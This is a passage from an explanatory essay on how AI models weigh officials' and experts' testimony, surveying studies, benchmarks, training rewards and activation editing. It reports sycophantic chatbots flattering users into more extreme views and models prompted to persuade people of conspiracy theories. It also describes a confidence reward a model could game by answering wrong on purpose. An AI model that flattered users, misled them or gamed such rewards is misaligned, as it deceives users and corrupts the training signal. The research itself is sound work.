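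If a user asks whether aliens have visited Earth without mentioning any official, the assistant doesn't need to say that Hellyer, a former Canadian defence minister, thought so. His office had nothing to do with how he came to believe it, and adding his title would make the claim look better supported than it is. The assistant should treat sceptics' credentials the same way, since a Nobel Prize in chemistry adds very little weight to someone's opinion that alien craft don't exist.

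### How such answers affect what people believe

A conversation with a model can weaken a conspiracy belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop was still there two months later. Belief fell for theories on many subjects, including aliens, the Kennedy assassination and Covid-19.

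A fall of a fifth takes someone from 80% to 64%, so the typical participant still thought the theory more likely true than false. About a quarter ended up below the midpoint of the scale. If the claim were as improbable as alien craft, most participants would still be far too confident in it even after a successful conversation.

In the experiment, the model did not reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened, which is some evidence that it was not simply talking people out of any belief they named. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

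Follow-up work suggests that the facts were the main reason people changed their minds. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the model's instructions and found that the effect largely disappeared when the model had to persuade without facts or evidence. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025), Esther Boissin and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. Belief fell by similar amounts in both groups. At least in that setting, an expert's title added little to the evidence, which supports a reply that focuses on the basis for Grusch's claims and what investigators found.

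AI models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), by Costello, Pennycook, Rand and several colleagues, reports an experiment in which 2,724 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. A version with its safeguards removed raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version did nearly as well. Participants whose model argued for the theory also rated the model more favourably, and trusted AI more afterwards, than those whose model argued against it.

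A further conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs, and instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to create such beliefs. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and the models that replaced it may behave differently.

A model can strengthen people's views just by agreeing with them, even if it has no instructions to promote anything. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's political views more extreme and more certain. Participants also preferred the agreeable chatbot to one that challenged them. A developer that trains on users' ratings will therefore tend to reward a model for wrongly agreeing with the believer who cites Grusch's oath.

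Making an assistant more persuasive can also make it less accurate. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, covers 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the training and prompts that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. The conversations were about political issues rather than conspiracy theories, but a developer who trained an assistant to debunk as effectively as possible might run into the same problem.

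These experiments tested models told to change someone's mind, whereas OpenAI tells its assistant not to try to persuade users. A single even-handed paragraph like the sample reply would probably move people less than three rounds of tailored argument. It also shouldn't be judged simply by how much it reduces belief, because a reduction is good only when the belief was too high to begin with. A user who correctly thought in March 2013 that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records would have been worse off if an assistant had talked them out of it.

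## How to test whether a model weighs officials' claims well

A good test rewards a model for changing its estimate when a source is informative and for keeping it when the source isn't. Suppose a claim starts at 10%. Testimony with a likelihood ratio of 20 should raise it to 69%, and testimony with a ratio of one should leave it at 10%. A model that answers 10% both times and one that answers 69% both times are equally wrong, since each misses one case by 59 points.

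Many tests penalize only models that defer too readily. For example, the "robustness rate" that Mammen and colleagues report is the share of answers that stay the same after an endorsement. The rate falls when a model switches to an endorsed answer, whether that answer is right or wrong, so a model that ignored every endorsement would score 100%.

*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, pairs two tasks so that a model can't pass both by always declining to answer. In one, the model sees a single untrustworthy document and should decline. In the other, it sees a reliable document and an unreliable one that contradict each other, and has to give the correct answer.

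### The source-swap test

The source-swap test asks a model the same question several times and changes only the named source of the claim. It works like this:

1. Ask for the model's credence in the claim without naming any source.
2. Ask again with an irrelevant sentence added, to see how far the answer moves when the prompt merely gets longer.
3. Add a source that endorses the claim, then replace only the description of that source, for example "a retired general" with "a retired bus driver".
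4. Start a new conversation each time, so that the model can't see its earlier answers.
5. Repeat the question in several wordings, and several times in each.
6. Do the same for other claims, some true and some false.
7. Compare the model's shifts with those that the sources' reliability would justify.

Small differences in wording can spoil the comparison. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) told models that an expert "chose" an option but that a student "guessed" it, so the verb could explain part of the gap between the expert's influence and the student's. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) guards against this by wording each source's estimate in four ways.

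Testers should measure shifts in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, so the shift in log-odds is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that the model's answers imply. A rise from 40% to 60% and a rise from 3% to 6.5% are both shifts of about 0.81, because each multiplies the odds by roughly 2.25. The second rise would look trivial in percentage points.

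### One item in full

Suppose the claim is that officials in an invented country are hiding a dangerous crack in its largest dam. The country is invented so that the model can't remember the answer. The speaker varies in four ways:

| Feature | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| High rank | A former deputy minister | A former employee with no title |
| Relevant field | Worked on dams | Worked on tourism |
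| First-hand knowledge | Saw the crack | Heard about it from colleagues |
| Evidence | Photographs that outside engineers have matched to the dam | Nothing |

Crossing the four features gives 16 versions. Here are invented credences for two imaginary models on seven of them, with each shift in log-odds from the version that has none of the features:

| Features present | Model A | Shift | Model B | Shift |
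|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | – | 3% | – |
| High rank only | 20% | 2.09 | 4% | 0.30 |
| Relevant field only | 4% | 0.30 | 5% | 0.53 |
| First-hand knowledge only | 4% | 0.30 | 10% | 1.28 |
| Evidence only | 5% | 0.53 | 30% | 2.63 |
| All except high rank | 9% | 1.16 | 72% | 4.42 |
| All four | 44% | 3.23 | 78% | 4.74 |

For Model A, 3% converts to odds of 0.031, whose logarithm is −3.48, and 20% converts to odds of 0.25, whose logarithm is −1.39. The difference, 2.09, is Model A's shift for rank, which means the title multiplied its odds by about eight. The verified photographs multiplied them by only 1.7. For Model B, the photographs multiplied the odds by about 14 and the title by 1.3.

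Model A assigns the claim a probability of 20% when a former deputy minister for tourism repeats it as a rumour, and 9% when it comes from a dam worker who saw the crack and produced verified photographs. Model B assigns 4% and 72%. A test that recorded only yes or no would show Model A rejecting the claim both times, and evaluators might praise it for resisting authority.

The other nine versions show whether a feature's effect depends on the other features. Rank should matter less once outside engineers have matched the photographs to the dam, because their finding doesn't depend on who supplied the photographs. Rank may deserve more weight if the deputy minister was in charge of dams and would have received the inspection reports.

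Some versions should also include worthless evidence, such as photographs of a different dam. Otherwise, the test could not distinguish a model that accepts any attachment from Model B. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that six models could usually detect fabricated statistics presented alone, but treated them as valid when summarising several sources that disagreed. Sometimes a model identified the fabrication in its reasoning and still endorsed the source.

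### Flip rate, Brier score and calibration error

The flip rate is the share of a model's correct answers that change to a particular wrong answer after a source endorses that answer. It leaves out questions the model got wrong to begin with, which makes a big difference. Ravikiran and Vohra found that GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option named in the prompt 21.4% of the time, but only 10.1% of the time on questions it had first answered correctly.

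Even then, some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, and some might have changed no matter what sentence was added. The flip rate also misses any change in credence that leaves the verdict the same. Most importantly, it doesn't show whether switching was reasonable, which it can be if the source is reliable enough.

Ravikiran and Vohra told four models that a source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and had it endorse the same wrong option in each case:

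| Model | Flip rate, 20% source | Flip rate, 50% source | Flip rate, 90% source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma had by far the highest flip rate for the 90% source, but its flip rate also changed the most with the stated reliability. Qwen's rate barely changed, so it seems to have responded to the mention of a source rather than to the number.

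The Brier score suits models that state probabilities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. A model that gives a claim an 80% probability scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. A model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Calibration error measures how far a model's stated probabilities differ from how often the claims prove true. Testers group claims that received similar probabilities and find the gap in each group between the average probability and the share that proved true. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

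The two measures can disagree about which model is better. Suppose officials make ten claims, of which two prove true, and two more imaginary models judge them:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in each of the 2 true claims | 20% | 60% |
| Credence in each of the 8 false claims | 20% | 10% |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 16 points |

Suppose two models assess ten claims endorsed by officials, and two of the claims are true. Model C gives every claim a 20% probability, so it is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a true claim from a false one. Model D gives the true claims 60% and the false ones 10%, which separates them completely but leaves a calibration error of (2 × 40 + 8 × 10) ÷ 10, or 16 points. Model C's Brier score is (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) ÷ 10, or 0.16. Model D's is (2 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.01) ÷ 10, or 0.04, which is better because lower scores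 mean smaller errors. Most users would be better off with Model D.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between very low probabilities, which makes it less useful for extraordinary claims. If such a claim proves true, a model that gave it a one in 1,000 chance and a model that gave it one in a million both score almost exactly 1. Their logarithmic scores, which are minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would be 6.9 and 13.8. Calibration is also hard to check at such low probabilities. Even if a model is right to give each of 100 independent claims a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of them proves true.

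Neither measure shows why a model did well. A model could score perfectly by having memorized how each case turned out, so testers also need the source swap to find out whether the source's reliability affected the answer.

### Finding an answer key

All three measures require knowing which claims are true, but many extraordinary claims from officials are never confirmed or refuted. Testers can work around this in several ways, each with a serious weakness.

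Testers can use old claims that have since been settled and ask the model to judge them on what was known at the time. Clapper's denial to the Senate in March 2013 would make a good question if every current model had not been trained on text about Snowden's later disclosures.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't fully work. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what was known before 2023. Some outcomes came before the models' training cut-offs and some came after. Models that followed the instruction would have done equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap between them, and only 33% for politics and geopolitics, the subjects closest to officials' claims. Models trained to reason at length had the largest remaining gaps, yet about 99% of their written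 reasoning didn't mention later events, so reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to check whether it used that knowledge.

Web search can reveal answers to test questions too. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) restricted Google searches to pages dated before each of 393 questions opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page still revealed the answer. One article from 2016, for example, had a list of related stories that included one about a missile launch in 2023. On a subset of the questions, pages with strong leaks improved a model's Brier score from 0.24 to 0.11. Testers would prevent much of this by using dated copies of web pages that can't be updated.

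The choice of pages can leak information about later events even when every page is old. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020. It returned an article about the Electoral College, which has no obvious connection with that date unless one knows about the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The choice of claims is also a problem. Claims get settled because somebody investigated them, leaked a document or confessed, so settled claims may differ from the ones users ask about.

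Answers to **questions about the future** can't leak, because nobody knows them yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* calls this the ideal method. But it is slow, and startling claims rarely come with a date by which they can be checked, so testers usually have to ask about some event that would follow if the claim were true. For example, after Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography in December 2026, a tester could ask whether anyone will publish a working attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve by the end of 2027. If nobody does, the weakness might still be real and secret.

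**Coherence checks** can be run without knowing whether a claim is true. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists conditions that sensible probabilities must meet. The probabilities that a claim is true and that it is false must add up to one, and two wordings of the same claim must get the same probability. A claim also can't be more probable than something that follows from it. If the government holds an alien craft, it holds a recovered craft of some kind, so a model that gives 5% to the alien craft and 3% to any recovered craft has made a mistake. A model can pass the first check and still be badly wrong, for example by giving 90% to the alien craft and 10% to its absence.

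**Panels of experts** can estimate how probable a claim is, or how much a piece of testimony should count, while the truth is still unknown, but their weakness is shared bias. In the spring of 2020, a tester assembling a panel on the origin of Covid-19 might well have recruited the scientists who had just condemned the idea of a laboratory accident. Asking the experts separately stops them from copying one another, but doesn't remove a bias they already share.

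AI graders can share a bias with the model they grade. El Lahib and colleagues used the same model to find leaks and to make forecasts, and acknowledge that it may have misread a page the same way in both roles. Ravikiran and Vohra cite several studies in which authority cues swayed models that were judging answers. A grader swayed this way might give high marks to a reply that trusts a general too much. If the model states a probability, a formula can score it without a grader.

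A model might give a probability of 3% when asked for a number, but write a reply to an ordinary user that implies even odds. Testers should therefore also show the model's ordinary replies to people who don't know its number, and ask them what probability each reply conveys.

Finally, testers can invent a source and state how often it is right. They can then calculate how much the source's endorsement should change the model's confidence in a claim, even if they don't know whether the claim is true. The test is clear-cut but artificial, because real officials don't have a stated accuracy rate.

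### Benchmarks that vary the source

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, calculated the correct shift for a source with a stated accuracy. On a question with four options, suppose the source is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. Its endorsement should then change an option's log-odds by:

log(3r ÷ (1 − r))

At 25% accuracy, which is no better than guessing, the shift should be zero. Below 25% it should be negative, because the source's choice is evidence against that option. Raising the accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the shift, but it added only 1.46 for Qwen 3.5-2B and 0.40 for Gemma 4-E2B. Both models moved towards the source's choice even when the source was no better than chance, and even when the prompt described the source as a malicious actor trying to mislead them. These are very small models, and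 larger ones may do better.

Larger models do vary widely in how they use a source's record. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 scenarios in which reports conflict. In one test, one source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then exchanged the two records and left everything else alone. In another test, they varied whether reports came from separate observations or from a single shared one. These are some of the results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

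| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices when records swapped | Effect of separate observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |

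All six models could identify the source with the better record, but Qwen3.8 never used that information in its choices. A test that only asked models to identify the more reliable source would have passed them all. GPT-5.4's choices depended heavily on whether the reports were independent and little on the sources' records, while the records mattered more than independence for GPT-6 Sol. Yet independence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points in a simpler comparison between two speakers who shared one observation and two who had separate ones. GPT-6 Sol can use independence, but seems to give it little weight when the records differ.

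In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a named news site gave a different figure. The sites were real, and their reliability scores combined ratings from several organisations. How far the models changed their answers had almost no correlation with the site's reliability (0.03) and slightly more with its popularity (0.07). Larger and newer models were better at moving towards accurate figures, but no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones.

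When the researchers asked the models to rate each site first, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with the real scores, and the models' shifts correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. The models therefore misjudged the sites and also made limited use of their own judgments. However, the researchers assigned figures to sites at random, so the reliable sites were wrong as often as the others. A model that noticed an absurd figure had good reason to ignore which site it was attributed to.

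Tests should also check whether a model accounts for an official's motives, such as selling a book. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, described 16 speakers who differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they gained from recommending a product. They compared each model's reactions with those of a formula that combined the model's own ratings of the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. The correlation was between 0.79 and 0.91 for four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, but below 0.2 for all three models tested on 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos. The models did worse on longer segments, so they may also struggle to judge long interviews and hearings. Because the formula used each model's own ratings, a model that consistently trusted the wrong people could still score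 well.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) is the benchmark closest to extraordinary claims. In an invented village, one man has correctly forecast the river level in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10 of 20. Each then endorses natural or spiritual explanations of village events, such as a recurring fever attributed to conditions in the goat pens or to spirits of the burial ground. Five of the six models rated the natural explanations 18 to 30 points higher when the better forecaster endorsed them, but rated the spiritual ones at most six points higher.

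Part of that gap could come from measuring in percentage points, because the spiritual explanations started at 7% or less. Guan checked this by telling the models to answer as residents of a village where people believe spirits exist, which raised the starting credences to between 26% and 63%. The gap remained in four of the five models.

The models were right not to treat a man's skill at forecasting river levels as knowledge of spirits. That skill doesn't obviously tell him what causes fevers either. His record may show that he is careful, which deserves some weight, but a rise of 18 to 30 points looks like the same mistake as trusting a general about vaccines.

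## How to train a model to weigh officials' claims

Ordinary training probably teaches a model to overrate officials. Raters who compare two replies about a secret programme or a rare disease usually can't check either one, so they may well prefer the reply that agrees with the official. Suppose an official answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, and raters can check 50 of the answers, 35 of which are right. The raters reward agreement with the official on those 35 and on all 50 they can't check. Agreeing with the official then earns a good rating 85 times in 100, so the model learns to treat the official as right 85% of the time instead of 70%.

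How far real raters do this is uncertain. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* that authoritative language often goes with positive feedback during training, which makes it an attractive shortcut. They add that if a cue predicts the right answer even weakly, a model that maximises its reward may rationally use it. Some deference is therefore correct, and the fault in the example is the extra 15 points.

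Penalising agreement with users doesn't remove those 15 points. GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 almost completely ignored a user who claimed expertise, but still adopted wrong answers from a "verified source". Developers have to train the weighing of sources separately, and can try at least five methods.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a formula gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence too, and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score:

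reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

If a model has a chance p of being right and states its confidence as q, its expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For any p, this is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then p², which is larger for likelier answers, so the model also has an incentive to give the best answer it can.

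The penalty alone would not have this effect, because a model could earn a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one causes a similar problem. An answer with an honest 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives general conditions for rewards that prevent this.

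Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions accompanied by several paragraphs of text. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer in two thirds of the examples, so the model had to detect when its evidence was incomplete. The usual reward left a calibration error of 37 points, and the new one cut this to 3 with almost no loss of accuracy. On six other sets of questions, the error was 46 points with the usual reward and 21 with the new one. That is a large improvement, but an error of 21 points still makes the model's confidence unreliable on unfamiliar subjects.

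When the researchers told the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error fell much less, from 37 points to 34.

Later work has found that reinforcement learning may not teach a model to state low confidence, which matters for extraordinary claims. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model tries, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models rarely try low confidence early in training. A model that nearly always says 90 or 95% seldom discovers that 5% would have earned more reward. In one training run described in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), average stated confidence stayed between 91 and 93% through 437 steps, while accuracy ranged from 69 to 81%. The researchers had tuned that run only lightly, but *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement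 Learning* (2026) also found that a model trained by Damani and colleagues' method almost never stated very low confidence on mathematics problems. A newer method in the same paper, CARE, ranked answers by confidence more accurately.

A model that can't report a probability of 1% for a claim could still answer "false" with 99% confidence. But the Brier penalty gives it little reason to be more exact, because the penalty barely differs between very low probabilities. A developer could use a logarithmic penalty if the claim were fixed in advance and the model had to supply only the claim's probability, because the model then couldn't give a wrong answer on purpose.

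These rewards could teach a model how much weight to give an official's word if the training questions included endorsements from sources of differing reliability, because the right probability would then depend on the source. The nearest work is perhaps *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which adapts the method to models that use tools and reports that the gains extend to noisy search results. This kind of training appears to be untested on officials' contested claims, and the shortage of settled claims that hampers testing would hamper it too.

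### Imitating an ideal reasoner

A model can also learn from the answers that Bayes' rule would give. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a simulated travel agent. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights, then learned which one the customer wanted. The customer's preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time stayed the same, so a good agent would improve as it saw more choices. The researchers also wrote a conventional program that started with every set of preferences equally likely and applied Bayes' rule exactly after each round.

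They then gave some copies of each model further training on the program's recommendations, and other copies further training on the flights that customers really wanted. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, had these success rates in the final round:

| Task | Before the training | Trained on the right answers | Trained on the ideal reasoner's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
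| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Online shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The ideal reasoner scored 81% on flights and was often wrong in the early rounds. Models still learned more from its wrong guesses than from the right answers. This is probably because each guess followed from the evidence so far, whereas the right answer often depended on preferences the customer had not yet revealed.

For officials' claims, it would also matter whether the answer key records the credence the evidence supported at the time or what turned out to be true. James Clapper's denial to the Senate in March 2013 should have lowered a listener's credence that the NSA programme existed from 75% to about 65%. An answer key written after Snowden's leak would put that credence at 100%, and a model trained on it might learn to ignore denials. The outcomes would average out over thousands of similar cases, but there are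 not that many like Clapper's.

The training carried over to hotels and real products, which it had not included. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, Google's own account of the work, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) add that the trained models gave more weight to choices that revealed more about the customer. An assistant needs a similar skill when one witness saw the craft and another only read about it. The benefit was smaller with 500 real people. The original models already did well with them, probably because most people like cheap flights, and the trained models beat the originals in only some model families.

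Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of the trained models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*. Gemma chose the same flight as the ideal reasoner 84% of the time after Bayesian teaching and 69% after training on the right answers. When it chose differently, it usually leaned towards the ideal reasoner's second choice. The researchers could read something like the ideal reasoner's probabilities from the model's middle layers, and altering them partly changed its recommendations. But Gemma matched the ideal reasoner less well when three of the customer's choices were random, which is a concern for a method meant to handle unreliable witnesses.

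Training a model to state better probabilities also doesn't guarantee that it will behave better. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded an eight-billion-parameter model for stating probabilities close to the correct ones in a statistical exercise, a weather forecast and a set of clinical notes. Its probabilities improved in all three, but its decisions, such as whether to issue a hail warning, improved much less when the researchers asked for them separately. Dividing the training between probabilities and decisions improved both. A developer should therefore train an assistant's ordinary replies as well as its stated probabilities.

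Bayesian teaching about officials is hard mainly because somebody has to program the ideal reasoner. The designers of the flight task knew every possible set of preferences, but for a minister's claim they would have to decide how often ministers say such things when they are false, and the model would learn any mistake they made. Using invented cases with stated frequencies would avoid this problem, as it does in testing. Qiu and colleagues only used tasks that involved guessing what a customer wanted, so it is unknown whether the skill would carry over to testimony.

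### Examples in which only the source changes

The source-swap test can also supply training data. A developer writes one claim, attributes it to several people, and sets a target for each version. Suppose the claim is that an invented town's water contains dangerous amounts of lead, and its prior is 2%:

| Who makes the claim | How they know | Assumed likelihood ratio | Target credence |
|---|---|---|---|
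| Retired general | A neighbour said so | 1.5 | 3% |
| Plumber | A neighbour said so | 1.5 | 3% |
| Laboratory director | A neighbour said so | 2 | 4% |
| Laboratory director | Tested the water | 50 | 51% |
| Laboratory technician | Tested the water | 50 | 51% |

The general and the plumber have the same target, so a model is penalized if it updates more on the general's claim. The laboratory director appears twice with very different targets, so the model can't succeed by learning that laboratory directors are trustworthy. It might still learn to assign 50 whenever it sees the word "tested". To prevent that, the examples would need to include people who tested the wrong town's water.

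This exact design seems to be untested, but researchers have tried several similar ones. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) describes training on about 15,000 examples in which each document carried a credibility label, which is one way to make the right answer depend on the source. However, the labels spared the model from judging credibility itself, which is the hardest part with officials because their credibility changes with the claim.

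Wang and colleagues used a simpler target, which was to ignore the cue altogether. They added a line such as "90% of people choose X" to two-option questions, and made sure that X was right exactly half the time. The model earned a bonus for giving the right answer when the crowd was wrong and a penalty for following the crowd into an error. It got no bonus for agreeing with a crowd that was right. They then tested whether the lesson extended to a cue the model had not met in training, an appeal to authority such as "Research shows X is correct":

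| Model | No cue | Authority is right | Authority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, before | 68.2% | 69.9% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, after | 77.1% | 74.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 66.2% | 69.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 80.8% | 89.4% | 74.0% |

Both models became more accurate whether the authority was right or wrong. The smaller one scored the same in either case, so it had apparently stopped using the authority. The larger one still did better with a correct authority and worse with a mistaken one, and the gap between its accuracy in the two cases grew from 9 points to 15. These results come from only 246 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

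Ignoring the crowd was the right policy in this training because the crowd was no more accurate than chance. Real specialists are much more accurate, so a model that applied the same policy to them would discard good evidence. The method therefore suits worthless cues better than officials of mixed reliability. A developer could adapt it by making some sources right 90% of the time and others 50%, and giving the model enough information to tell them apart.

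Developers can also train a model to report what influenced its answer by changing or removing one piece of information. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), researchers removed an outside suggestion, checked whether the model's answer changed, and trained the model to name the suggestion only if it had made a difference. Four open models' scores rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90 on a measure where guessing scores 0.50. Training on several kinds of information partly carried over to claims of expertise, while training on users' suggestions alone made the models worse at reporting the other kinds. An assistant trained this way might tell a user that its answer relies on a general's word, but it would not necessarily rely on the general any less.

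### Written principles and a model that grades

A developer can write down principles for a good answer and have another model grade replies against them, instead of setting a target for every example. One principle might be "Prefer the reply that explains how the speaker could know, and give no credit for rank alone." The grading model compares two replies, and its choices replace human ratings in training. This takes much less work than writing targets, and it applies to replies in ordinary prose, where no formula can score the wording.

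A grader used in training, like one used in testing, may itself defer to titles. Wang and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, which correctly answered that the Great Wall of China is not visible from space but changed its answer when told that most people disagreed. Every model trained with a grader that behaved this way would pick up the same fault.

Telling a model to resist such pressure may not help. Wang and colleagues also tried written instructions against bias, without training. With these instructions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on questions with no cue fell from 66.2% to 40.9%, which is worse than guessing between two options. A larger model would probably follow the instructions better, and grading a reply is a different task from answering a question. But before relying on a grader, a developer should run the source-swap test on it by changing the official's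 title in a pair of replies and checking that the grades stay the same.

Training on written principles could teach a model to distinguish between sources, because the principles can explicitly cover access, relevance and independence. This approach is untested for officials' claims.

### Editing the model's internal signals

Some researchers alter the model's computations while it generates an answer instead of retraining it. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. If the activations shift consistently whenever a source endorses an answer, researchers can estimate that shift and subtract it.

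Kumar and Chopra averaged a model's activations over prompts in which a verified source backed a wrong answer, and subtracted the average for the same questions without a source. Scaled to a length of one, the difference is a direction v. They then removed that direction from the activations h:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

The product h · v measures how far the activations point along v, and α sets how much of that to remove. For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then h · v is 3. Setting α to 1 removes the part along v and leaves the rest unchanged, so h′ is (0, 4). Setting α to 0.5 removes only half of that part, so h′ is (1.5, 4).

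The researchers also estimated a direction for users' endorsements and removed each in turn. These are the changes, in percentage points, in how often three models followed a wrong source:

| Model | Source direction removed | User direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −69.6 | −10.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −77.5 | −9.4 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −64.3 | 0.0 |

Removing the source direction cut deference by roughly 65 to 80 points, while removing the user direction barely changed it. This is more evidence that eliminating sycophancy leaves deference to sources in place. In a fourth model, OLMo-2, removing a direction for the model's general assistant persona reduced deference just as much, so the researchers could not tell what had caused the drop.

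In a separate experiment, the researchers removed a more general "authority" direction, estimated from both correct and wrong endorsements. The share of wrong answers that followed the source fell from 42.7% to 5.2% in Qwen3.5, and by 16 to 30 points in three other models. Removing the direction had little effect in Gemma-4, where the share fell only from 58.7% to 55.8%. Gemma-4's direction could be used to detect an endorsement, but it did not control whether the model followed it.

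Kumar and Chopra found no loss of ability on two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics. They used only 300 and 200 questions for each model, so the tests could have missed losses of roughly 6 to 14 points.

Mammen and colleagues built their direction without mentioning any titles. They wrote correct answers to the same questions, once in the style of an expert and once in the style of a novice, and took the difference in activations. Subtracting this direction brought the models' accuracy back towards its normal level when a physician endorsed a wrong answer, and adding it made the models give more weight to low-ranking people's claims. Models therefore seem to represent expert titles and expert prose in related ways, which suggests that the subtraction could change how a model reads any technical text, including a sound report by someone who examined the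 evidence.

### Whether removing deference discards good testimony

Experts are usually right, so removal could make a model less accurate. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether their edited models could still benefit from a correct source, and they say a later evaluation should. Based on the results for DeepSeek's small reasoning model, an edit that made it ignore a physician who was right 90% of the time would lower its score on medical questions from about 85% to 54%.

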